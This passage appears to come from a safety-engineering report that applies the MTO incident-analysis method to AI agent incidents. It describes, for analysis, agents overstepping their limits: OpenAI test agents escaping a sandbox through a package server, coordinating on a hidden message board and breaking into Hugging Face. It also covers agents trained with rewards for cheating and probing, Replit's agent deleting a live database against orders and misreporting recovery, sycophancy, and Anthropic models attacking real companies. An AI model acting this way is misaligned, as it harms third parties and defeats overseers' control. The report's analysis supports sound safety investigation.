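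| Education and competence | Training data, feedback, learning methods | What training supervisors receive |
| Work environment | Exposure to malicious or sensitive material | How many alerts each supervisor handles |

The framework has counterparts to seven of the ten headings, but they nearly always concern the agent. "Education" becomes the training of the model, and "instructions" becomes its system prompt. The framework lists 46 possible causes: 17 system factors, 12 contextual factors and 17 cognitive errors. None of them is explicitly a decision by a manager or employee. Developers' choices appear only as properties of the product. An analyst can record that feedback rewarded the wrong goal, but the list has no entry for a team that had no time to check the feedback.

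This gap is surprising because Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS, which has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences. They say their list is incomplete, but the omissions they mention are field-specific causes and factors that future incidents may reveal. MTO has gaps too, since Bento's headings do not prompt investigators to look for poisoned training data or a hidden instruction on a web page. A team could sensibly use the MTO headings for the whole incident and the agent framework to explain the agent's actions.

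Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) come close to this combination in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents. They adopt the three kinds of cause and add an analysis of organisational decisions, which they consider as important as the technical analysis. Investigators would ask whether the company had used the agent for something it was not designed to do, ignored warnings from tests, or let staff become too reliant on it. But in recommending a standard classification for incident reports, they name only the original three kinds and cover organisational decisions only with the phrase "among other things". If insurers adopt that wording, reports may well omit organisational decisions.

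Few companies examine their own organisation in this way before an incident either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) attributes most safety-related failures partly to problems in risk management, but notes that audits of organisational safety are uncommon in AI.

### What causal analysis still lacks

Investigators of AI incidents have no shared rules for what a finding about causes should contain. Sidhu and colleagues compared reporting frameworks and found substantial differences. The European Commission's template starts with open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The OECD's framework includes, from the outset, a question about whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. Open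 questions can produce uninformative answers unless an investigation follows, but detailed categories may require knowledge that nobody has yet.

The frameworks differ partly because people disagree about whether a report should contain enough information for a causal analysis or only identify an incident that deserves investigation. There is also no agreed way to classify incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, hosts several classification schemes but has not applied any of them to all its entries. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

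Their own proposals cover the organisation more fully than the framework for agents does. Under these proposals, companies would preserve records of design changes made after release, assumptions about risk, oversight structures, and routes for approval and escalation. Their template for incident reports includes boxes for "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps", as well as for data, model and system issues.

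The template requires reporters to mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, but it does not require this for causes. A company can therefore tick "model issue" without indicating how sure it is. One of the schemes in the AI Incident Database already avoids this problem by labelling each technical cause "known" or "potential".

### Whether MTO suits AI agents

Hollnagel and Speziali would probably class an AI model as intractable, because people only partly understand how it works and developers may change it before anyone has finished describing it. Hochstein considers agents the most complex software humans have ever built.

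How tightly an agent is coupled to other systems depends on where it works. An agent that sorts files on one laptop is loosely coupled, especially if the owner has a backup. But three providers' models account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a defect in one model can affect many companies at once. An agent with broad permissions may also do damage faster than its supervisor can react.

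Hollnagel and Speziali advise against using methods for tractable systems on intractable ones, because they cannot explain those systems adequately. Taken literally, this advice rules out using MTO to explain the AI model. In 2008 they also predicted that systems would gradually outgrow even the most powerful methods of the time within five or ten years.

A single incident can be easier to describe than the system that produced it. Hollnagel and Speziali make this distinction for CREAM, which they recommend mainly for tractable systems because it emphasises the tractability of past events. Similarly, a complete transcript makes a single agent run easier to describe. Many of the surrounding decisions, such as approving a release or granting access, are ordinary office work and also leave records.

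MTO is therefore suitable for a contained incident such as the deleted photographs, where a familiar kind of damage stayed on one laptop. It also suits the organisational side of larger incidents, but if several agents interact or the damage spreads between companies, STAMP or FRAM would probably suit the incident as a whole better. MTO cannot explain why a model made a particular choice, because that requires experiments on the model.

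### A system that changes during the inquiry

An AI agent may change while investigators are still collecting evidence, unlike the valve at the plant, which stayed closed until the team photographed it. *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), the abstract of a QCon San Francisco talk by the resilience engineer Vanessa Huerta Granda, describes how developers update models, agents receive new tools and permissions, and prompts change, so the system may already be different by the time anyone acts on the findings.

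Evidence outside the company can disappear too. Trout and colleagues give the example of a web page that diverted an agent with hidden instructions and has since changed or gone offline. Even the company's own logs may not last. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Norway's petroleum regulator takes two to three months to publish an investigation. If an AI inquiry took as long, the default logs would be deleted before it finished unless someone saved them at the start.

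Before anyone repairs the system, the team should save the model version, settings, system prompt, permissions, tool versions and any outside pages the agent read. If the agent is still doing damage, staff should cut off its access first and record exactly what they changed.

Investigators also have to separate what caused the incident from what is wrong with the system now. If the company has since replaced the model, only a test of the new model can show whether the problem is gone. A recommendation to add a line to the system prompt may be obsolete before the report appears, while a rule that someone tests every new model before it gets permission to delete files would also cover later models.

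### A standard for naming root causes

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. "The model was misaligned" can be a true and important finding, but like "operator error", it should not end an inquiry, because it does not explain how the model came to behave that way or why its behaviour could do harm.

Other short explanations have the same weakness. Trout and colleagues criticise stopping at "the chatbot hallucinated", because the cause may be poisoned training data, a malicious prompt or a flawed system prompt, and each needs a different remedy. The AI Incident Database attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", a technical fault. Ezell and colleagues note that more information could have shown whether the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers had led to biased feedback.

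For every cause they name in a report, investigators should give evidence and assess what would have happened without that cause. If they find misalignment, they should also examine what in training may have produced the behaviour, why tests missed it or the company released the model anyway, and why the agent had enough access to do harm. They can answer "unknown" if they explain how they tried to find out.

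For the deleted photographs, with some invented details, the findings might look like this:

| Cause | Evidence | Without this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent compared file names but not contents | Commands in the transcript | The agent kept the photographs in 19 of 20 new runs that required it to compare contents |
| The agent could delete files permanently | Saved permission settings | The woman could have recovered the files from the recycle bin |
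| The developer had removed a confirmation step | Change log and minutes of the decision | She would have seen the list, but might not have noticed the mistake |
| Tests did not include similar file names | Test records | The developer might have found the fault before release |

The explanation "the model was misaligned" would cover at most the first row, and perhaps not even that, since the agent may have been trying to do what the woman wanted. The checks also differ in strength. The team can re-run the model with a changed instruction, but it has no equivalent test for the managers' decision to remove the confirmation step. For such decisions it has to rely on records, interviews and comparisons with similar products, so it should state its conclusions more cautiously.

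A cause that passes the check may not be the only one worth fixing, and removing it may not prevent other incidents. Hollnagel and Speziali made the second point about root causes in general.

A developer could also misuse this standard by listing so many organisational causes that a dangerous model seems minor. Some models may be capable enough to get around any permission setting or supervisor, and then the fault in the model would matter most. Investigators can say so under the standard if they give evidence that the other barriers would also have failed. They would still have to explain why the company deployed such a model.

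## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident analysed with the MTO method

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI has since published a long account of what the agents did and a shorter one of what its staff did. This analysis is the author's own and is based on published accounts, without interviews or access to the logs.

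### What happened

The main source is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. It is a post-mortem, an account of an incident and its causes written by the organisation where it happened.

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack to learn which safeguards they need. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. However, they could fetch software packages from an internal server that ran a program called Artifactory, and that server could reach the internet.

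Two models took part in the incident. Most of the activity came from Internal Model 1 (IM1), a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained IM1 to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller role. OpenAI sells a version of it.

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the package server, although they were supposed to work separately. In July, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks did this again, and used the notes to share tools and ask for help. They got past the technical controls by combining previously unknown software flaws with login details that people had left exposed online. They then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

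Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board and about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Much of this hacking could not have raised the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the correct answers. Some had read the test's public paper and code, and reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's own grader did not check this.

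The agents also influenced one another. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

### Mandate and evidence

OpenAI set the scope of its own investigation. Its technical report focuses on technical lessons, while a separate review covers how staff respond when models misbehave in training and tests. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, and METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behaviour independently.

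OpenAI's technical report covers three subjects from the Norwegian offshore template for a mandate in detail, namely the course of events, the technical causes and the recommendations. It covers the organisational causes and the quality of the early response much less, because they belong to the separate review. Anyone who applies MTO to the technical report alone will therefore find mostly technical causes, unless they keep track of what is missing.

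Nearly all the public evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI itself, and its accounts differ in places. The blog post's timeline lists the rebuilt package server under 8 July, but according to the technical report, the server was online on 6 July and tests resumed on 7 July. The chart below follows the technical report, which gives many times to the minute.

### The event-and-cause chart

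1. **8 May: An agent tries to reach the internet through the package server and fails.**
   - Its task depends on online files that it cannot open.
   - OpenAI did not mean to set an impossible task.
2. **26 May: Agents reach the internet.**
   - They have exchanged information on the server since mid-May.
   - Many workloads share one credential for the server.
3. **About 26 May: An internal team sees an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access.**
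   - Nobody yet understands what this means for containment.
4. **27 June: On-call staff advise that a test run need not stop.**
   - A monitoring tool has raised an alert about activity inside the research network.
   - Responders have traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board.
   - OpenAI has no specific rules for escalating misbehaviour by agents.
5. **5 July: Responders find that agents have taken control of the package server.**
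   - The agents' heavy traffic crashed the server the day before.
6. **6 July: OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online.**
   - Staff have blocked the known route and removed the shared credential.
   - The leaders in charge of the response are unaware of the message board.
7. **7 July: OpenAI resumes its hacking tests.**
   - Staff consider the problem with the server fixed.
8. **8 July: Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board.**
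   - OpenAI trained IM1 while the first board and the internet access existed.
   - The server has other flaws that nobody has found.
9. **11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face.**
   - They infer that Hugging Face may hold the solutions to their tasks.
   - OpenAI does not monitor the agents' written reasoning in these tests.
   - Hugging Face's own software has unknown flaws.
10. **16 July: Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI system it cannot identify.**
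11. **19 July: OpenAI detects unusual activity and starts to stop the tests.**
    - Agents have attacked OpenAI's own network, which sets off an alert.
12. **20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in.**
    - Its staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.
13. **21 July: OpenAI discloses its part in the incident.**

Two of the causes are inferences. OpenAI probably had no specific rules for escalating misbehaviour before the incident, since it announced them afterwards. It doesn't explain why it resumed the tests, so the cause under 7 July is only the most likely interpretation of the repairs it describes.

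OpenAI's technical report ends with its own table of key events. It starts on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file of their own to the package server, and includes dozens of actions by agents. OpenAI left out the three points at which people could most easily have changed the outcome: the team's observation in May, the advice of 27 June and the resumption of tests on 7 July. The report mentions all three elsewhere.

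The US Department of Energy's test for significant events separates these points further. The failed attempt on 8 May was a warning, but the incident would very likely have happened without it, because other agents found their own way out. The resumption on 7 July is significant because these agents could not have broken into Hugging Face four days later if OpenAI had kept the tests suspended. The advice of 27 June is harder to judge, since stopping one run might only have delayed the next.

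The chart also gives the delays before OpenAI detected the activity that led it to stop the tests:

| Earlier event | Days until 19 July |
|---|---|
| A team sees the message board and disallowed internet access (about 26 May) | 54 |
| Staff receive an alert and let the run continue (27 June) | 22 |
| Responders find that agents control the package server (5 July) | 14 |
| Agents begin the break-in at Hugging Face (11 July) | 8 |

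Hindsight makes these delays look worse than they may have seemed at the time. In late May the team had seen an agent do something odd, but nobody knew that it would end in a break-in at another company. OpenAI seems undecided on how much its staff should have seen. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

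Criticism of the response to the June alert depends less on hindsight, because the responders had already found that agents in a supposedly isolated test were using the server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. However, ExploitGym is a hacking test, and people who expect an agent to hack may well regard signs of hacking as normal. An investigator would need to ask the on-call staff how they interpreted the findings at the time before calling their advice a mistake.

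Luck also played a part in the detection. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network triggered the alert on 19 July, but those attacks had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. Without them, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the intrusion back to it.

### The change analysis

Two baselines are useful here: what OpenAI does in its products or would normally intend, and what it had done in earlier tests.

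| Factor | Products or intended practice | The incident | New compared with earlier tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Filters, instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions | OpenAI ran the tests without them to measure the models' full ability | No |
| Credentials | Each workload has only the access it needs | Many workloads shared one credential until early July | Probably not |
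| Tasks | Every task has a solution | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Probably not |
| Model | The agent stops or asks for help when it is stuck | IM1 rarely gave up, and worked with other agents | Yes |
| Resumption | Tests resume once staff understand what went wrong | Tests resumed before the leaders in charge knew about the message board | Yes |

The reduced safeguards stand out when the test is compared with OpenAI's products as the baseline, and OpenAI emphasises them. It reports that in later experiments its usual product instructions and software cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI had routinely run such tests with reduced safeguards. They were therefore a latent condition, like the flat battery in the smoke alarm, and cannot explain why this test ended in a break-in when earlier ones apparently did not.

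The unsolved tasks were also a latent condition. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have checked this beforehand. An agent that gives up easily would only have failed these tasks, but IM1 kept working on them, and the longer it worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and find the board.

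OpenAI's review of past training runs explains part of this persistence. In one run that contributed to IM1, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and were sometimes rewarded for it. For example, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and earned the reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Data sharing between agents that should have worked alone also rose sharply during training.

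The shared credential had its main effect before the July break-in, when it let agents build the first message board during training. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, and the agents managed without it. By July, IM1 had already learned from that training period. OpenAI had cleared the board when it rebuilt the server, but it resumed testing with a model it had trained while the board was in use.

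This is why the diagnosis on 5 and 6 July was incomplete. The responders treated the event as a compromised server, and within two days they had found the flaw, reported it to the manufacturer and repaired their own system. That was a quick and competent response to a server fault, but it did not address why the agents had attacked the server, and the agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild.

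### The barrier analysis

The status codes are those of Tinmannsvik and Kjellén: B (not implemented), C (not activated), D (did not work as intended) and E (worked).

| Type | Barrier | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Isolated sandbox without direct internet access | Agents found an indirect route | D |
| Technical | Repairs to the package server | Kept agents off the internet for less than two days | D |
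| Technical | Product safeguards | OpenAI did not apply them | C |
| Technical | Automatic monitoring of written reasoning | OpenAI used it elsewhere but not in these tests | C |
| Technical | Network monitoring | Raised an alert on 27 June, but OpenAI reports none from 8 to 13 July | D |
| Technical | The model's own restraint | Some agents refused, but others continued | D |
| Human | On-call staff assess an alert | They found the message board and let the run continue | D |
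| Human | Responders stop the tests | They began to do so on 19 July, hours after the alert | E |
| Administrative | Researchers escalate misbehaviour to security leaders | The leaders in charge in July did not know about the board | B |
| Administrative | Someone approves a restart only after a full diagnosis | OpenAI does not describe any such check | B, or unknown |
| Outside OpenAI | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion | It did so after agents had copied code and data | E |

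Some of these codes are debatable. OpenAI may have had a general duty to escalate that the team in May did not follow, in which case C would fit better than B. Coding the reasoning monitors as C assumes that staff could have switched them on for ExploitGym without much extra work.

The escalation row is the most revealing. At least two groups at OpenAI knew about the message board before July: the internal team that saw it in late May and the responders who investigated the June alert. The leaders who handled the July compromise did not know about it. The technical report shows that information failed to pass from one group of responders to the next, only eight days apart. Training researchers to report odd behaviour would not have prevented that failure. OpenAI's blog post mentions only the May team, which makes the problem look like one between researchers and security staff.

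On 19 July, a slow response gave agents time to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's systems and take control of part of its research infrastructure. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. The alert came at about five o'clock on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The June alert fell on a Saturday, and the one about the package server came on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. OpenAI does not discuss weekend staffing, but an MTO team would check it, as the team in the pump example checked the evening shift.

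Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder spread through several of the company's internal systems "over a weekend". Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its cover had been thinner on some days.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring system eventually flagged the intrusion, and staff closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. During the investigation, commercial AI models unexpectedly refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events within hours.

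### Causes in the three groups

The next table applies the standard for naming causes proposed earlier. The agents' misbehaviour has no category of its own.

| Group | Cause | Evidence | Without this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | A team did not recognise the importance of what it saw in May | OpenAI's statement | OpenAI might have investigated weeks earlier |
| Human | On-call staff judged on 27 June that the run could continue | Technical report | That run would have ended, but later ones might have gone ahead |
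| Technical | Training rewarded agents for cheating and probing | OpenAI's review of training runs | IM1 would probably have been less inclined to leave its sandbox |
| Technical | The package server gave agents an indirect route to the internet | Dated server events | Agents would have needed another route |
| Technical | The test contained tasks that no model had solved | Results and message board posts | Fewer agents would probably have searched elsewhere for answers |
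| Organisational | OpenAI did not extend its reasoning monitors to these tests | OpenAI's statement | By OpenAI's estimate, its current monitors would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in |
| Organisational | Information about the message board did not reach the leaders in charge | Both of OpenAI's August accounts | They might have kept the tests suspended |
| Organisational | OpenAI resumed tests after an incomplete diagnosis | Dates of the repair, restart and break-in | These agents would not have broken into Hugging Face on 11–13 July |

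As with the closed valve, some causes could go in another group. An analyst might call the June advice organisational, since the staff who gave it had no specific rule to follow. The unsolved tasks could be a technical cause, because they are part of a technical test, or a human one, because a person chose to use them.

The evidence is strongest for the last row and weakest for the two human causes, where OpenAI reports what people did but not why. There is good evidence that training rewarded cheating, but experiments are needed to find out whether IM1 would have stayed in its sandbox without those rewards.

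If one cause should be called the root, the best candidate is that OpenAI let tests resume without requiring anyone to establish why the agents had broken out. A rule requiring this would have applied in July whichever flaw the agents used, and it would also help with future models. This cause fits Andersson and Rollenhagen's definition of a root cause because an organisation is supposed to control its own restarts. The choice is still a judgement about where OpenAI could best have acted. A model that had not learned to break out might also have prevented the incident, but any company can delay a test, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee such a model.

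OpenAI instead describes the incident as an outlier that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. This is hard to accept in full. The break-in at Hugging Face was exceptional in scale, but according to OpenAI's own chronology, the conditions behind it had occurred repeatedly over two months. The agents that tried to get out in May were not working on ExploitGym. One was filling in a spreadsheet and another needed a protein database, but they too had tasks they couldn't complete as set and turned to the package server.

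Other causes involved interactions between companies, an area where Milch and Laumann found that MTO gives investigators little guidance. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had supplied software with several unknown flaws. On 26 May agents had already used other people's exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face, though OpenAI considers that episode unrelated. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. Three days later the two companies compared credentials and found that they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up OpenAI's server name. If the companies had exchanged such details on 17 July, they might have made the connection sooner, although it is unclear how much Hugging Face knew by then.

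The MTO chart is clearly weak here because it puts hundreds of agents in a single row, as if they were one actor, although they divided up work, gave one another instructions and sometimes disagreed. The chart can record that an agent went ahead after another posted "GO", but it cannot show how a group of agents moved step by step from sharing notes to attacking a company. FRAM would probably suit that part of the investigation better, which the organisational findings do not depend on.

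### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI's plan has four parts: security, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and incident response.

The security measures separate risky tests more strictly from the internet and from other internal systems, using several independent controls so that a single flaw is not enough to break the separation. OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the research environment where the incident began. It is also building tools that let responders stop all runs of a given test at once.

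OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The alignment measures include rewarding agents that identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. OpenAI also wants to teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, such as a "GO" from another agent. In August it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it tested these and other measures.

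The incident response measures deal most directly with the organisational causes. OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

These measures match the causes fairly well, and the 30-minute limits are specific enough for an outsider to check. If the measures had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would probably have paused the tests before agents began reading OpenAI's secrets at 14:43. They would have made less difference on 27 June if staff had still not considered the activity severe. Responders that day knew the alert was genuine but let the run continue. The rules on what counts as severe are therefore more important than the time limits, because faster alerts do not help if staff consider the activity acceptable.

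OpenAI's plan still has gaps. OpenAI trains agents to stop when a task is impossible, but it has not announced a check for impossible tasks before a test begins. Much of the plan describes work that OpenAI "is developing", without completion dates or named owners, although the offshore guide advises that measures be time-bound. OpenAI also does not say how it will measure whether the new escalation rules work. It could do so by planting a harmless message board in a test and timing how long security leaders take to hear about it.

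### Who decided, and why

OpenAI names the decisions that let the incident develop but gives almost no information about how its staff made them. An MTO team would want to interview the people involved about at least these points:

- **Late May:** Whom did the team tell about the message board, and did it know whom to tell?
- **27 June:** Did the on-call staff know about the earlier observation? Did they have the authority to stop the run, or could they only advise someone else?
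- **7 July:** Who approved the restart, what had they read about the compromise, and what would a longer pause have cost?
- **Before the tests:** Who decided that the reasoning monitors need not cover them, and was the reason cost, time or a belief that the sandbox was secure?

The answers could change the analysis considerably. If the on-call staff had no power to stop the run, the cause under 27 June would be mainly organisational. If a manager restarted the tests to keep to a release date, a rule on who may approve restarts would help only if the approver could resist the same pressure. OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence for or against such pressure, so an investigator should record it as unknown.

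There may be good reasons to leave out names, and reviewing people's decisions fairly takes longer than listing server events. OpenAI says its review of these processes is continuing and will lead to further improvements, but it has not promised in either August account to publish the findings. Without them, outsiders can assess the new rules but can't tell whether they address what went wrong.

### What has emerged since

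Members of Congress soon asked OpenAI about the missing decisions, and it replied on 31 August. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, the company promised closer monitoring and said it was building automatic shutdown. Representative Greg Casar, who had led the request, called the reply insufficient. Casar (2026) listed questions he considered unanswered, including how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access and whether, as reported, staff had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. He also asked for the agents' instructions and scoring incentives, which investigators would need to tell a badly specified task from a badly trained model.

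Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 9 September and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He described the decision to keep testing after the warning signs as reckless. Liu reports that, according to Hawley, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) argued that the useful questions were now why the tests had restarted, who had authorised this, and where the May observation had gone. An MTO chart raises nearly the same questions.

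More is known about similar incidents, which investigators look for under the offshore template. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure to say that it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. In a September letter requesting a full list of similar incidents, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

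OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Later that month it reported that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. Altman described a continuing review of agents' internet access during training and tests (SecurityWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*). In October the company disclosed four further incidents. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

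OpenAI was looking much harder for incidents by the autumn, so the additional cases do not show that its agents were behaving worse. They do make it harder to describe the Hugging Face break-in as an outlier. Two critical cases were discovered late, which suggests that the failure to recognise warnings extended beyond one team in May and one shift in June.

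## What companies have published about other incidents and release decisions

OpenAI has explained in detail how its agents got past the package server before the Hugging Face break-in, but not why its staff restarted the tests. Four other cases help show whether such gaps are typical. OpenAI released a model update and withdrew it within days, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database, Anthropic's models broke into real computers during tests, and, in a separate case, Anthropic's models submitted forms to live government websites.

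### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

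OpenAI explained the episode twice. The first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is a short post from the same week that attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term user feedback and mentions no warnings before the release. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) much preferred the second, which reminded him of a good post-mortem on a service outage.

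The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a technical cause and the decision to launch. One change in the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, but it calls this an early assessment.

Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new version:

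- Its automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy.
- Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it.
- Some of the experienced staff who tried it out said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

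OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that had done well on every measurement. It released the update because users had responded well, and now says this was "the wrong call".

The favourable measurements were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the A/B test was a poor barrier against this particular fault. The staff who tried the model had doubts about it, but those doubts, unlike a failed safety evaluation, could not block a launch.

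To judge the decision without relying on hindsight, an investigator would need to know how often testers had called a model slightly off when nothing was wrong with it. OpenAI doesn't say, nor does it say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts or what the consequences of a delay would have been.

OpenAI's remedies address the release decision. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and try some updates on volunteers first.

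### The Replit agent that deleted a live database

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs software for its customers, many of whom are not programmers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business network SaaStr, spent several days building an application with it and posted about it on X. By his account, he had told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

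Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X within days, calling the deletion unacceptable and writing that it should never have been possible. Replit had started to separate customers' development databases from their live ones automatically. It was also working on a mode that would let customers plan with the agent without it changing anything. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem.

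Separating the databases is a good remedy because an agent that has no access to live data while it develops software can't destroy that data, even if it ignores an instruction. Lemkin's instruction was an administrative barrier, which worked only as long as the agent followed it.

Masad did not explain in his posts why Replit had sold the agent without this separation, or say whether other customers had already lost data. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked". An investigator should give this little weight, because the model wrote it after the event, in reply to an angry customer, and the explanation may have had nothing to do with what produced the command.

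### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic published an assessment of all four in September.

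An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models then did the following:

- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. It tried to give up seven more times. In the end it broke into an unrelated party's machine, where it read one person's personal information.
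- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not find the answer on its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with almost the same name. It did this in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, and the model used these to get into a security company's database.
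- **An unreleased research model** lost its target when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours. It went looking elsewhere, broke into another company's system and stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a test.) It reasoned that the models had believed the prompt and mistaken real computers for parts of the exercise. In September, after further analysis, it largely withdrew this explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

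Anthropic's first account of the incidents concentrated on the open connection, which made the models look better than they were. The connection was a real cause, and Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened without it. People usually worry about the opposite mistake, in which a company blames the model and looks no further.

Most of what is known about the organisational causes comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published between the other two accounts. The company had relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the test environment. In April it had started a major security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but the effort overlooked tests, especially those run by partners. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests had finished.

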